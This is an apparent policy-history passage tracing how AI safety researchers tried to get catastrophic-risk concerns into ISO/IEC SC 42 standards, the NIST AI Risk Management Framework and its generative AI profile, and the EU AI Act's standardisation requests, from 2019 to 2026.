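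The plan also shows what the working groups expected to do within 12 months, within 36 months and after five years or more. For the year to autumn 2026, the functional safety group planned a joint ballot with an IEC committee and the European standards bodies' AI committee on a three-part technical specification to succeed the technical report TR 5469. The data group planned work on how AI agents manage context. Within three years, the group on use cases hoped to identify projects on AI agents and on people working alongside machines.

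The testing group put a specification for systems that keep learning after release in the category furthest in the future. SC 42 had named such systems as a source of unpredictability in 2020, so at least a decade will have passed between that warning and an agreed way to test them. The functional safety group reported no interest in new projects that far ahead.

One group, Working Group 5 on computational approaches, listed a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more, which means September 2030 at the earliest. The plan contains no explanation of the topic. The group's other projects are about measuring performance, training models efficiently and making them smaller, so the group may have meant how to build or measure general systems. A topic about the dangers of such systems would more naturally belong to the group on trustworthiness, whose plans are not among the examples.

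The date is also strange given the committee's own vocabulary. The main definition in ISO/IEC 22989 covers systems that do a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, and such systems were already in wide use when Working Group 5 wrote its list. The group presumably meant the stronger sense in the note. The British standards body's catalogue lists the vocabulary as current but under review, so SC 42 has a chance to decide which sense it means.

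## Safety researchers' attempt to enter standards work, 2019 to 2022

Peter Cihon urged AI safety researchers to help write these documents more than a year before SC 42 published the first of them. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published Cihon's report in April 2019, with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival.

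The case for joining standards work began with competition between countries. Governments may relax their oversight to attract an AI industry, and Cihon thought the resulting harms could range from biased systems to "existential threats to human life". Cihon mentioned existential danger only once in the main argument. Cihon used "advanced AI" to mean systems much more capable than those of 2019 but well short of AGI.

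Shared standards could spread safe practices and give competing laboratories some assurance about one another's conduct. Standards also make an industry more efficient, and Cihon expected some researchers to worry that this might speed up the race between laboratories. Cihon replied that safety standards, and the trust they create, would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but did not expect the market to provide those standards.

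### Why the market would not provide them

Cihon compared costly standards to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose a safety procedure costs a laboratory 3 units and saves 2 units of expected losses for each of two competing laboratories. If both adopt it, each saves 4 and spends 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one adopts it, that laboratory loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each laboratory therefore does better by skipping the procedure, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and neither gains anything.

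A certificate can change this. If customers or regulators make it worth 2 units to a laboratory, the laboratory gains 1 by adopting the procedure alone and 3 by adopting it alongside its rival, so it benefits either way. But an experiment inside a laboratory has no customers, and outsiders may not know it took place. Cihon therefore thought that standards become harder to encourage the further they are from a sale. World trade rules would not help either, because they cover products and the processes for making them, not basic research.

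Cihon sorted the projects under way in January 2019 by who would want them and what they applied to.

| | Products | Ways of working |
|---|---|---|
| Firms benefit from adopting it | SC 42's vocabulary and its framework for machine learning; IEEE projects on transparency (P7001), personal AI agents, concepts for ethical robots, wellbeing, privacy terms and facial recognition | IEEE projects on ethical design (P7000), data privacy, bias and rating news sources |
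| Someone has to enforce it | IEEE's fail-safe design project (P7009) and its ethics certification programme | IEEE projects on children's data, employees' data and nudging |

Twelve of the 17 entries are in the top row, including both from SC 42. A standard for safe AI research would have belonged in the bottom-right cell, next to nudging and employees' data. Some placements are debatable. For instance, Cihon put P7001 among the standards firms would want for themselves, although a detailed log of a robot's decisions mostly benefits accident investigators and the public.

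### Why Cihon preferred SC 42

The IEEE's projects were further along and easier to join. To take part in SC 42, a researcher had to join a national committee and then seek appointment as an expert. In the United States, committee membership cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. Cihon still judged SC 42 the better place for long-term work.

Cihon favored ISO and IEC over the IEEE because of what happens to standards after publication. Governments had written ISO standards into regulation, but Cihon could find no such mandates for IEEE standards. The IEEE had claimed only in 2017 that its standards qualified under world trade rules, and nobody had tested the claim. ISO had succeeded worldwide with standards that need enforcement, while the IEEE had no comparable experience. Governments also had more influence at ISO and IEC, and their involvement had made enforced standards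 more effective in the past.

These are good reasons to expect an SC 42 standard to be adopted more widely, but they don't show that SC 42 would agree to write one on safety research. The IEEE had already published a chapter on superintelligence twice, and SC 42 had published nothing similar. The argument from trade rules was also weakest for the standard Cihon most wanted, because those rules don't cover basic research.

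In a July 2019 article for United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series, Cihon wrote that China and the United States had both sought to lead SC 42. Cihon described the arrangements for its secretariat, chair and first meeting as a compromise, and noted that the American chair worked for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

### What Cihon wanted researchers to do

Cihon's finding that the concerned laboratories were "conspicuously absent" rested on little evidence. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that fed into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. For the IEEE, Cihon observed one working group and interviewed the chair of another. Google's presence also shows that a company could take part without its safety researchers, because large firms often have standards teams that work mainly on products.

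Some organisations considered standards a job for later. OpenAI had promised in its charter to share research on standards, but it tied this promise to a future in which it would publish less of its other work. The Partnership on AI was developing best practices instead of formal standards.

Cihon advised laboratories to hire or train people who understood the committees. He suggested that researchers joining SC 42 start with its report on the robustness of neural networks, and that those joining the IEEE choose P7001 or P7009, where they could help shape the scopes to "support the governance of long-term risks". But P7001's drafters left AGI for a later revision, and P7009's finished scope no longer mentions the procedures for measuring and certifying fail-safe behaviour that had attracted Cihon.

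Another option was to write a standard elsewhere and bring the finished version to ISO. Bell Laboratories had developed the C language before ISO standardised it, and Adobe had done the same with PDF. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. JTC 1 also let approved organisations submit finished specifications directly to a vote of the national bodies, and more than a hundred had passed. Cihon suggested that the Partnership on AI could apply to become one of these organisations.

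Cihon also outlined two possible standards, the first of which would have researchers complete a checklist before starting a project. They would record a precise specification of what the system should do, the steps taken to make it robust, and the methods for checking and controlling it. The headings came from DeepMind's safety team. For best practices, Cihon cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the papers listed in the IEEE's chapter on AGI, so at least one proposal for a standard drew on that chapter.

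Later standards could make the checklist much stricter by defining high-risk projects and specifying precautions for each level of risk. Independent certifiers would check compliance, perhaps by monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. Such enforcement would have intruded heavily on private research, and Cihon acknowledged that it might be novel.

The second standard would set a consistent way to measure what AI systems can do, so that safety rules or international agreements could refer to the results. ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions had played a similar role in climate policy. But Cihon conceded that the standard would have to wait for the basic research it depended on, which is close to what the explanation from standards of evidence predicts.

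### The submission to NIST

The market argument soon reached the US government. In February 2019 an executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, to plan the government's work on AI standards. NIST invited comments, and the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, responded with *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), dated 6 June. It wrote the response with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Future of Life Institute, where one of the chairs of the IEEE's AGI chapter worked. Two researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contributed.

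The groups warned NIST against relying mainly on what companies said they needed. Companies want standards that win customers, satisfy regulators or protect them in court, so the observed demand "likely underrepresents" the need for standards on safety research. The groups wrote that nobody would meet that need without more government involvement.

The reasoning is familiar in economics but hard to test, because NIST would also see low demand if companies were right that they didn't need such standards. Separate evidence of danger is therefore needed. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners cited technical papers on AI safety and wrote that increasingly capable systems "could pose serious risks", without using the words "catastrophic" or "existential".

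They gave NIST five ideas:

- certificates for models trained to withstand hostile or unfamiliar inputs, with tests that provide guarantees
- a graded scale of explainability
- a common way to explain a model in the vocabulary of its users' field, such as finance or medicine
- Cihon's safety process for research and development
- machine-readable declarations, in which a developer would state, for example, which side effects of a system it had considered and how it had tried to limit them

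The groups wanted the explainability scale to reflect whether an explanation shows what the algorithm actually did or only rationalises the result afterwards. This could have helped with P7001's problem of convincing but false answers.

The safety process was meant to address problems that AI could cause during research, before anyone had a product to sell. According to the Center for the Governance of AI and its partners, existing work on safety standards concentrated instead on fail-safe design, inspired by industries such as aviation. They proposed that the government signal that it would require compliance in its contracts, including for safety during research, which no other customer was paying for.

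Yet the groups also said that the existing federal policy of leaving leadership on standards to the private sector was adequate. This meant asking companies to lead on a subject that the groups themselves said companies had little reason to raise. They may have thought NIST would reject anything bolder, or that procurement would be enough to correct the incentives.

The submission matters for the participation explanation because it shows what advocates requested when they had the chance. They expressed their concern about catastrophe as requests about robustness, explanations, side effects and research procedures. A committee could have accepted all of these requests and still published a standard that didn't mention catastrophe. The absence of that word from a later standard is therefore weak evidence that a committee rejected their advice.

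### The Partnership on AI at SC 42

Cihon had advised the Partnership on AI to become a liaison organisation, which would let it comment on drafts and nominate experts to working groups. It had done so by September 2020, though there is no evidence that Cihon's advice was the reason. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020) lists the Partnership's liaison officers as Terah Lyons (then its executive director), Peter Eckersley and Steven Adler. Tarek Besold of Germany was the committee's officer for the liaison.

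SC 42 seems to have welcomed the new participants. In 2019 it had identified bringing in more consumers, academics and researchers as a challenge, and a year later it reported that outreach had produced a more diverse set of experts and liaisons. ISO's list still included the Partnership as a liaison that December. A longer, undated ISO list includes both the Partnership and the IEEE, so the planned link between SC 42 and the IEEE did eventually form.

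The Partnership's contribution is much less clear. SC 42 named the Partnership's officers in the plan but described no proposal or comment from them. Safety-critical AI was one of the Partnership's six themes, alongside subjects such as fairness and labour. In June 2019 the Center for the Governance of AI and its partners identified a project on documenting machine learning systems as the Partnership's work most relevant to technical standards. If the officers took their most developed work to SC 42, it was probably about transparency.

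The Partnership represented many interests, including those of its founding companies, and its officers may never have raised catastrophic risk. Its liaison with SC 42 is therefore weak evidence of what happens when advocates of work on catastrophic risk join a committee. The liaison does show that an organisation with some interest in AI safety could get a formal place at SC 42 by 2020.

### Safety researchers on the committees

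At least one person concerned with advanced AI served in a national delegation. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, represented Belgium on SC 42 and on JTC 21, the European standards bodies' AI committee, until 2024. Foresight Institute's short profile *Nick Moës* lists these roles but not when they began or what Moës proposed.

In an online discussion, one participant objected that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Koen Holtman, who sat on JTC 21 and described himself as an alignment researcher, replied that this was less of an obstacle for a committee than it seemed, because "deciding not to agree is always an option".

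Suppose a committee is writing a standard that defines when a system is safe enough to sell. If its experts can't agree on any evidence that would show a certain kind of system to be safe, that kind of system can't comply, and its developer can't sell it where the law requires compliance. Holtman thought the most unpredictable systems would be the easiest cases, since experts would quickly agree that no method could verify them. The EU's AI Act would offer developers some other routes to the market, but Holtman thought none of them avoided expert scrutiny altogether.

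If Holtman is right, the effect of requiring evidence depends on whether the law makes compliance with the standard a condition of sale. A danger that nobody can test for tends to drop out of a voluntary standard, and firms carry on as before, but under a mandatory standard the same uncertainty can keep the product off the market. This argument applies only when a committee has already agreed to judge whether the system is safe, and SC 42's management system standard does not judge that. A condition of sale also would not stop a laboratory from running a dangerous experiment on a system it isn't selling.

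Holtman described how the process works but did not report how a committee had received a proposal on catastrophic risk. The clearest sign of an organised attempt to make such a proposal came in 2023, when *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised jobs at the AI Standards Lab. The group was writing contributions to standards on AI risk management, "including catastrophic risks", and its immediate aim was to speed up JTC 21's work for the AI Act.

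The lab wanted two or three full-time analysts for 8 to 12 months at $25 to $35 an hour. At 160 hours a month, their wages would have totaled between $64,000 and about $200,000. The charities that funded AI safety research could afford that, so a lack of money alone can't explain why so little of this text had reached the committees before. It was probably harder to find people with the right knowledge and a reason to spend a year on committee drafts.

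Researchers have since obtained more senior roles. James Gealy of the non-profit SaferAI edits an SC 42 document on benchmarking and attacking language models to find their weaknesses, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. Gealy also edits a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications.

### Reasons to stay away

A few years after Cihon's 2019 report, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, debated whether standards were worth the effort. They were responding to *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a post about transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. One commenter, Seb Krier, had not seen much on standards from that community since Cihon's report.

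One commenter doubted that standards could make such a system safe. The commenter argued that a careful developer would have to go beyond any standard, so complying with one would only be a distraction. Even worse, in the commenter's view, standards could slow down the most responsible developers while the least responsible ignored them and won the race. Another commenter, who worked in the field, replied that leading companies would face public scrutiny and want to be seen taking part, and pointed to the success of web standards such as HTTP.

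The sceptic answered that web protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers had patched afterwards. The main disagreement in the comments on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* was whether AI failures could also be fixed afterwards, since people who fear an irreversible failure do not expect a second chance. Supporters had more modest hopes. One thought standards could steer research towards understanding how models work, restrict an AI agent's access to the internet, and give governments a basis for monitoring agreements, even if they never specified how to align a system.

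Others worried about standardising a method too early. One commenter recalled the long contest between rival computer networking protocols and warned against hastily standardising the losing approach. The danger would be greater in AI safety, because a laboratory could satisfy an auditor with a method that later turned out not to work. Before 2019, some people also feared that any public engagement might damage policy work on AI safety. Cihon had noted this fear and presented standards bodies as a place where experts could have direct influence.

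The process was also slow, and P7009 took about seven years. In the United Nations University article, Cihon argued that a standard normally takes no more than four years, which compared well with the nearly 40 years the OECD's privacy principles took to gain much force. But even four years is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Two other concerns were the price of copies of standards and the time that meetings take away from research. In the forum discussion, Cihon, posting as pcihon, agreed that researchers' time was valuable. He suggested that laboratories, like large companies, have dedicated staff follow the committees and ask a researcher to comment on a draft or attend a single meeting.

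By then Cihon had also become more cautious about what standards could do. They are best at spreading good practice from the leading organisations to everyone else, and Cihon saw a "key limitation" in the difficulty of influencing the leaders themselves. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because the most capable systems come from a few leading companies. Cihon did not think the problem was insurmountable, and suggested that people concerned about alignment might set up their own standards body. Cihon also proposed regularly surveying experts to identify which safety practices were mature enough to standardise.

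Some researchers found an easier way into standards work through NIST, which had begun to write a framework for managing AI risk. Tony Barrett, a risk analyst working with colleagues at Berkeley, concentrated on this framework and related standards, "particularly on issues affecting AI safety and catastrophic risks". He later worked for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (Barrett 2023, title page, in *Future Proof?*), which had funded Cihon's report. NIST published its drafts and invited anyone to comment, so Barrett's group could submit written comments without joining a national delegation, and other people could read them.

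## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2024

The framework that Barrett's group commented on is voluntary advice from one US government agency, not an international standard, and NIST warned in an early draft against using it to certify AI systems. Yet in the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST advised organisations to halt work on an AI system where "catastrophic risks are present". None of SC 42's main documents singles out catastrophic risk. Because NIST's drafts and the comments on them are public, outsiders can trace how the advice was added.

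### A mandate from Congress

Congress directed NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to write the framework. NIST described its task as helping organisations "manage the many risks of AI" and promoting trustworthy development and use. That description, like SC 42's scope, is broad enough to include catastrophic risk but does not mention it.

NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022, and released the final framework on 26 January 2023. It also held three workshops. According to the web edition of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. NIST called the process "consensus-driven", but nobody voted on the text.

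The question of evidence came up before NIST had drafted anything. In its first request for information, NIST warned that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed for inclusion" in the first version. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* objected that the phrase was highly subjective and could lead NIST to accept too much risk wherever the science was uncertain.

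### Four functions

NIST divided risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid. The company maps the risks by working out where and how it will use the system, what could go wrong and who would suffer, including hospitals that might lose power. It measures the risks by analysing each one, with numbers where possible, perhaps by testing the system in simulated heatwaves. It manages them by ranking them and deciding whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each one. The govern function covers the policies and responsibilities for this work, such as who may order the system to be shut down. In its online text, NIST makes senior leaders responsible for setting the organisation's attitude to risk management.

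NIST defined risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, and listed society and the planet among what can be harmed. In the earlier example of a company whose AI might do $1 trillion of damage, the full $1 trillion would count.

However, NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept unless a law, regulator or professional rule sets a limit. A company could work through all four functions and still accept a large risk to other people, as it could under SC 42's management system standard. The advice to stop when there is a catastrophic risk is an exception.

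### How catastrophic risk entered the text

In the first of its ten comments in 2021, the Future of Life Institute asked NIST to address "catastrophic or even existential risks" by managing the combined risk from unlikely but severe effects, and by ensuring the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. Some of its examples were fairly ordinary, such as a recommendation algorithm that might radicalise only 0.1% of a service's billion users, or a million people.

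NIST adopted much of this comment almost word for word. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) used the institute's description of effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", and recommended both of the institute's approaches. But NIST changed "catastrophic or even existential risks" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks" and removed a reference to general AI. As with the IEEE's chapter on superintelligence, the most alarming language was removed before the public saw a draft.

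Other advocates had made similar requests. In 2021 researchers at UC Berkeley asked NIST to count global catastrophic risks among the "societal scale" issues it planned to cover, including accidents and misuse that could affect large numbers of people. But the close match in wording makes the Future of Life Institute the most likely source of the passage. This is strong evidence for the participation explanation, since one organisation submitted a comment and NIST published much of it as its own text within months.

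The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) thanked NIST for the passage on catastrophic risk. In the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, from March 2022, NIST dropped the passage without explaining why. NIST still mentioned large-scale harm to the financial system and to supply chains, and noted that some risks might grow in the long term. It also wrote that some risks raise the question of whether anyone should build the system "at all".

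### The requests to put it back

In April 2022, three groups asked NIST to restore the discussion of catastrophic risks to society. The Future of Life Institute suggested bringing it back in the final version. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggested reinserting the whole passage as one option. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, called it the most important omission in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*.

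The requests may not have been independent. Barrett had offered on the Effective Altruism Forum to talk to anyone in AI safety who was preparing comments. The institute, the governance centre and Barrett's centre at Berkeley had also written to NIST together in 2019, avoiding the word "catastrophic". Now they could quote NIST's own use of it.

Barrett's group and the governance centre both pointed out that NIST's guide to assessing security risks already included "catastrophic adverse effect" in the top category of its impact scale. The argument suited a cautious agency because it presented catastrophic risk as something NIST already dealt with. But the guide's threshold is much lower than the advocates had in mind. An event can qualify by causing one organisation a major financial loss, or by killing or gravely injuring individuals, so the precedent supported using the word "catastrophic"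 more than it supported covering disasters that affect a whole society.

Barrett and colleagues also challenged NIST's plan to respond to new risks "as they emerge". They accepted that adapting is often sensible when uncertainty is large, but considered it inadequate on its own for a hazard already identified as catastrophic and irreversible, because nobody can adapt after the event.

They were also concerned that many products now relied on the same few general-purpose models. Suppose ten hospitals use separate AI systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten systems are built on one model and a flaw in that model causes the failures, the chance could be as high as 1%. A company that tests only its own product would find the same 1% failure rate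 in both cases.

The Future of Life Institute listed six ways such risks can build up, and asked NIST to have testers look for each. One was accumulation over time. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An organisation that looks only a year ahead could dismiss the same danger as unlikely.

Support for the general idea extended beyond these groups. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) summarised a comment that Chaudhari had sent to NIST anonymously.

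### The advice to stop

In the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, NIST gave more practical guidance instead of restoring the old passage. It said that where an AI system presents the highest risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has sufficiently mitigated the risk. Its examples were imminent harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk.

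NIST did not name a source for this advice. The Future of Life Institute is again a plausible one, because in April it had asked NIST to mention catastrophic risk again and to give clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. The new text did both. But NIST had already listed stopping as a possible outcome of the map function in its concept paper, so the April comments most likely persuaded it to name catastrophic risk as a reason to stop.

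In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Barrett's group asked NIST to keep the advice. Another commenter, Daniel Eth, singled it out as valuable. Amazon Web Services sent detailed edits to the second draft and called the tone of a passage on bias "alarmist", but proposed no change to the sentence about stopping.

The strongest resistance came from ITI, a trade association for large technology companies. It wanted NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk high, and argued that a lack of data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. ITI did not ask NIST to delete the advice to stop, but its proposal would have greatly weakened that advice for risks such as loss of control, on which there was little data in 2022.

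NIST accepted half of ITI's point but left out the argument about halting. NIST wrote in the final version that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is "either a high or low" one. By adding "or low", NIST also ruled out the opposite mistake, where a company treats a danger as small because it has no test for it.

The advice to stop survived with small changes, one of which matters. In August, work was to stop until the organisation could sufficiently "mitigate" the risk, but in January "mitigate" became "manage". Managing a risk can include accepting it or transferring it to someone else, so a company could read the final wording as permission to resume without making the system any safer. NIST probably did not intend this, since an organisation that can accept a catastrophic risk has no reason to stop.

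It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk is "present". Nearly any powerful technology has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, and NIST cannot have wanted to halt them all, but it gave no probability or size of harm that would trigger a stop. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and a critic who puts it at one in ten could both claim to be following the framework.

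### One editor instead of many votes

NIST took suggestions from critics of all kinds. Barrett's group suggested that organisations' risk management would be "enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and those words are in the final version. The final version also includes ITI's complaint about the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods". Amazon proposed a sentence explaining that the developer of a pre-trained model can see risks differently from the company that deploys it, and NIST used it with few changes. Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consultancy, objected that the material on priorities did not belong under risk tolerance. NIST gave priorities their own heading, to which it also moved the advice to stop.

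NIST also turned down requests from both sides. The Future of Life Institute wanted the characteristics of trustworthiness to include generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and loyalty (whether it serves its user or someone else). Neither is among the seven in the final version. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked unsuccessfully for a guiding principle on aligning AI with human values and intentions. ITI asked repeatedly for a fifth function, on responding to incidents, but NIST did not add it.

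SC 42 published its guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, in February 2023, only weeks after NIST's framework. As Amazon Web Services pointed out, both documents build on ISO 31000. NIST and SC 42 had access to the same research on AI, so a lack of evidence can't by itself explain why only NIST singled out catastrophic risk, although SC 42 may have wanted stronger evidence than NIST did.

The Future of Life Institute emailed its comments to NIST and had to persuade only the agency's staff. To comment at SC 42, it would have had to go through a national body or obtain liaison status, and the text would still have needed the national bodies' votes.

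NIST had sole control over the framework's text, so it could remove a passage more easily than a standards body whose members vote. In March 2022 it dropped the text on catastrophic risk without explaining why, and commenters had no vote to keep it in. Publishing the drafts partly made up for this, because advocates could see the change and ask within weeks for the text to be restored.

It may also have helped that companies could ignore NIST's advice, which gave Amazon little reason to oppose a sentence about stopping. The same sentence might have met much more opposition in a standard that companies needed for certification.

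### The Berkeley guidance

The framework applies to every kind of AI in every industry, so it contains little detail about catastrophic risk. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offers advice on identifying and managing events with "very high or catastrophic consequences", for NIST to use in its framework or for companies to apply directly. Barrett and colleagues revised it in February 2023, after NIST had released the final framework.

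Much of their advice concerns the map function, because a company can't manage a danger it never lists. They wanted developers to consider a system's possible misuses as well as its intended uses. NIST made one small change in this direction when it accepted the Berkeley group's suggestion to add "abuse or misuse" to a passage on hostile use of a model.

The UC Berkeley researchers also wanted developers to examine a system's objective before building it. In their comments on NIST's second draft, they proposed asking what "perverse or adverse behaviors" the objective might reward. A social media company that asks this about an engagement-maximising algorithm might realise that the objective would reward promoting extremist content. The IEEE's committee on AGI had raised the same problem in 2016, but the Berkeley researchers turned it into a question a project team could answer in a meeting.

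The 2022 guidance recommended a separate supplement for general-purpose AI. NIST calls such supplements profiles, and each one applies the four functions to a particular technology or setting. Barrett and other Berkeley researchers published their own in November 2023, without waiting for NIST. It adds something to every function:

- **Govern:** the developer of a general-purpose model takes on the risk work that it is better placed to do than the companies building on its model.
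- **Map:** the developer identifies foreseeable misuse, considers whether the effects could be severe or catastrophic, and sets limits on unacceptable risk.
- **Measure:** red teams, whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses, look for dangerous capabilities.
- **Manage:** the developer decides whether to go ahead at each major stage, and can release the model gradually.

Under the profile, developers track an important risk even if they cannot yet measure it, and take it into account when deciding whether to go ahead. NIST's own measure function takes a similar but milder approach, in which organisations document the risks they can't measure. Neither method shows how dangerous a system is, but both stop a risk from being dropped just because no test for it exists. The explanation from standards of evidence predicts that a standards committee will drop risks for that reason.

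### The generative AI profile

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told NIST to write a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, from false statements to environmental damage. One is that a model could make it easier to get information about, or the ability to design, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

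This was a more specific treatment of catastrophic risk than anything in the 2023 framework, and NIST included it although the evidence was mixed. It cited research finding that the language models of the time gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. It also noted that anyone making such a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment. NIST therefore considered it enough that researchers had begun to test for the danger, and did not require proof that it was already large.

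NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence behind them, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. None of the twelve entries is about losing control of an AI system, but one covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, which testers could also measure. The explanation from standards of evidence predicts that misuse would enter before loss of control, as it did here, and NIST stated its evidence requirement explicitly.

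The profile was less strict about the remedies it suggested. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* pointed out that some of the suggested actions relied on immature technology, such as certain ways of identifying AI-generated content. It recommended sorting the actions by how ready the technology was.

The executive order also limited the subject matter by exempting military and national security AI from most of its provisions. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to extend the framework to these systems anyway, arguing that NIST already wrote standards related to national security, including some for detecting chemical, biological and nuclear materials.

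In the same month as the profile, NIST's new AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for clearer guidance on how developers work out a reasonable level of risk, and for developers to explain how uncertain their conclusions are when they rely on proxy tests (CDT, 2024). Developers use such tests because they can't safely test whether a model would help a real terrorist. For example, they might test whether the model helps volunteers answer questions about laboratory methods, but a good score would not show that the volunteers could make a weapon.

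### NIST since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre's brief therefore still included the part of catastrophic risk that testers could measure.

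In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan that called on NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not call for removing the advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present. NIST had promised a formal review by 2028, but it now describes version 1.0 as "being updated".

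## Rules for frontier AI and the place left for standards, 2023 to 2026

The European Union went further than NIST. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks from AI, which it calls "systemic". The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice on what that duty involves, rather than asking a standards body to work it out. It gave the standards bodies a different part of the Act, on AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring.

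### What the Commission asked the standards bodies for

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* places the Act in the tradition of EU product safety law, in which lawmakers set general requirements and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means public authorities must prove that the product breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

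CEN and CENELEC, roughly the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern "high-risk AI systems". This legal category depends mostly on what people use a system for, so it includes software that ranks job applicants but does not include a frontier model just because the model is powerful.

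Timing explains part of this. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. They had not yet agreed on it when the request went out. But the Commission replaced the request in June 2025, when the Act had been in force for almost a year. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), kept the same ten areas and still covered only high-risk systems. The code of practice was less than three weeks from publication, so the Commission may have seen no need for a standard as well.

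JTC 21's standards will still matter for frontier models that companies build into high-risk products. Suppose a supplier sells a hospital a system, built on a frontier model, that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The supplier would have to show that the system ranks patients accurately and that staff can override it. But the Commission asked for standards on the risks a system poses in view of its intended purpose, and a triage system's purpose does not include helping to design a pathogen. The underlying model's ability to do that would mostly be a matter for the code.

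### Whose risk the ISO/IEC standards manage

JTC 21 could build on international work, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC documents as European standards. In October 2024, researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, described in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* what the Act needed from standards and how far the existing ones fell short. They found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using them. The Act instead requires companies to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

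The Act uses much the same definition of risk as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers harm to anyone. But SC 42's risk management guidance uses the ISO 31000 definition, under which a company that considers only its own finances can ignore any harm beyond the amount it can lose.

The JRC researchers also objected that ISO/IEC documents often describe how an organisation should run itself, whereas the Act regulates products. They added that a document containing only guidance cannot give anyone a presumption of conformity, which rules out SC 42's risk management guidance in its present form. The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. In the 2025 request, it told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless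 they could ensure that the texts fit the Act's purpose and approach.

The JRC's criticism is a little too broad for 42001, which does require an analysis of effects on individuals and societies. The criticism is stronger on what follows the analysis, because 42001 doesn't require anyone to show that a safeguard works to an agreed level. The JRC researchers wanted companies to show this through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds.

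The researchers, however, were concerned with harm to individuals, such as patients whom a system misdiagnoses or applicants it unfairly rejects, rather than with catastrophe. JTC 21 could correct everything they criticised and still publish nothing about an engineered pandemic or a model that its developer can no longer shut down.

### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

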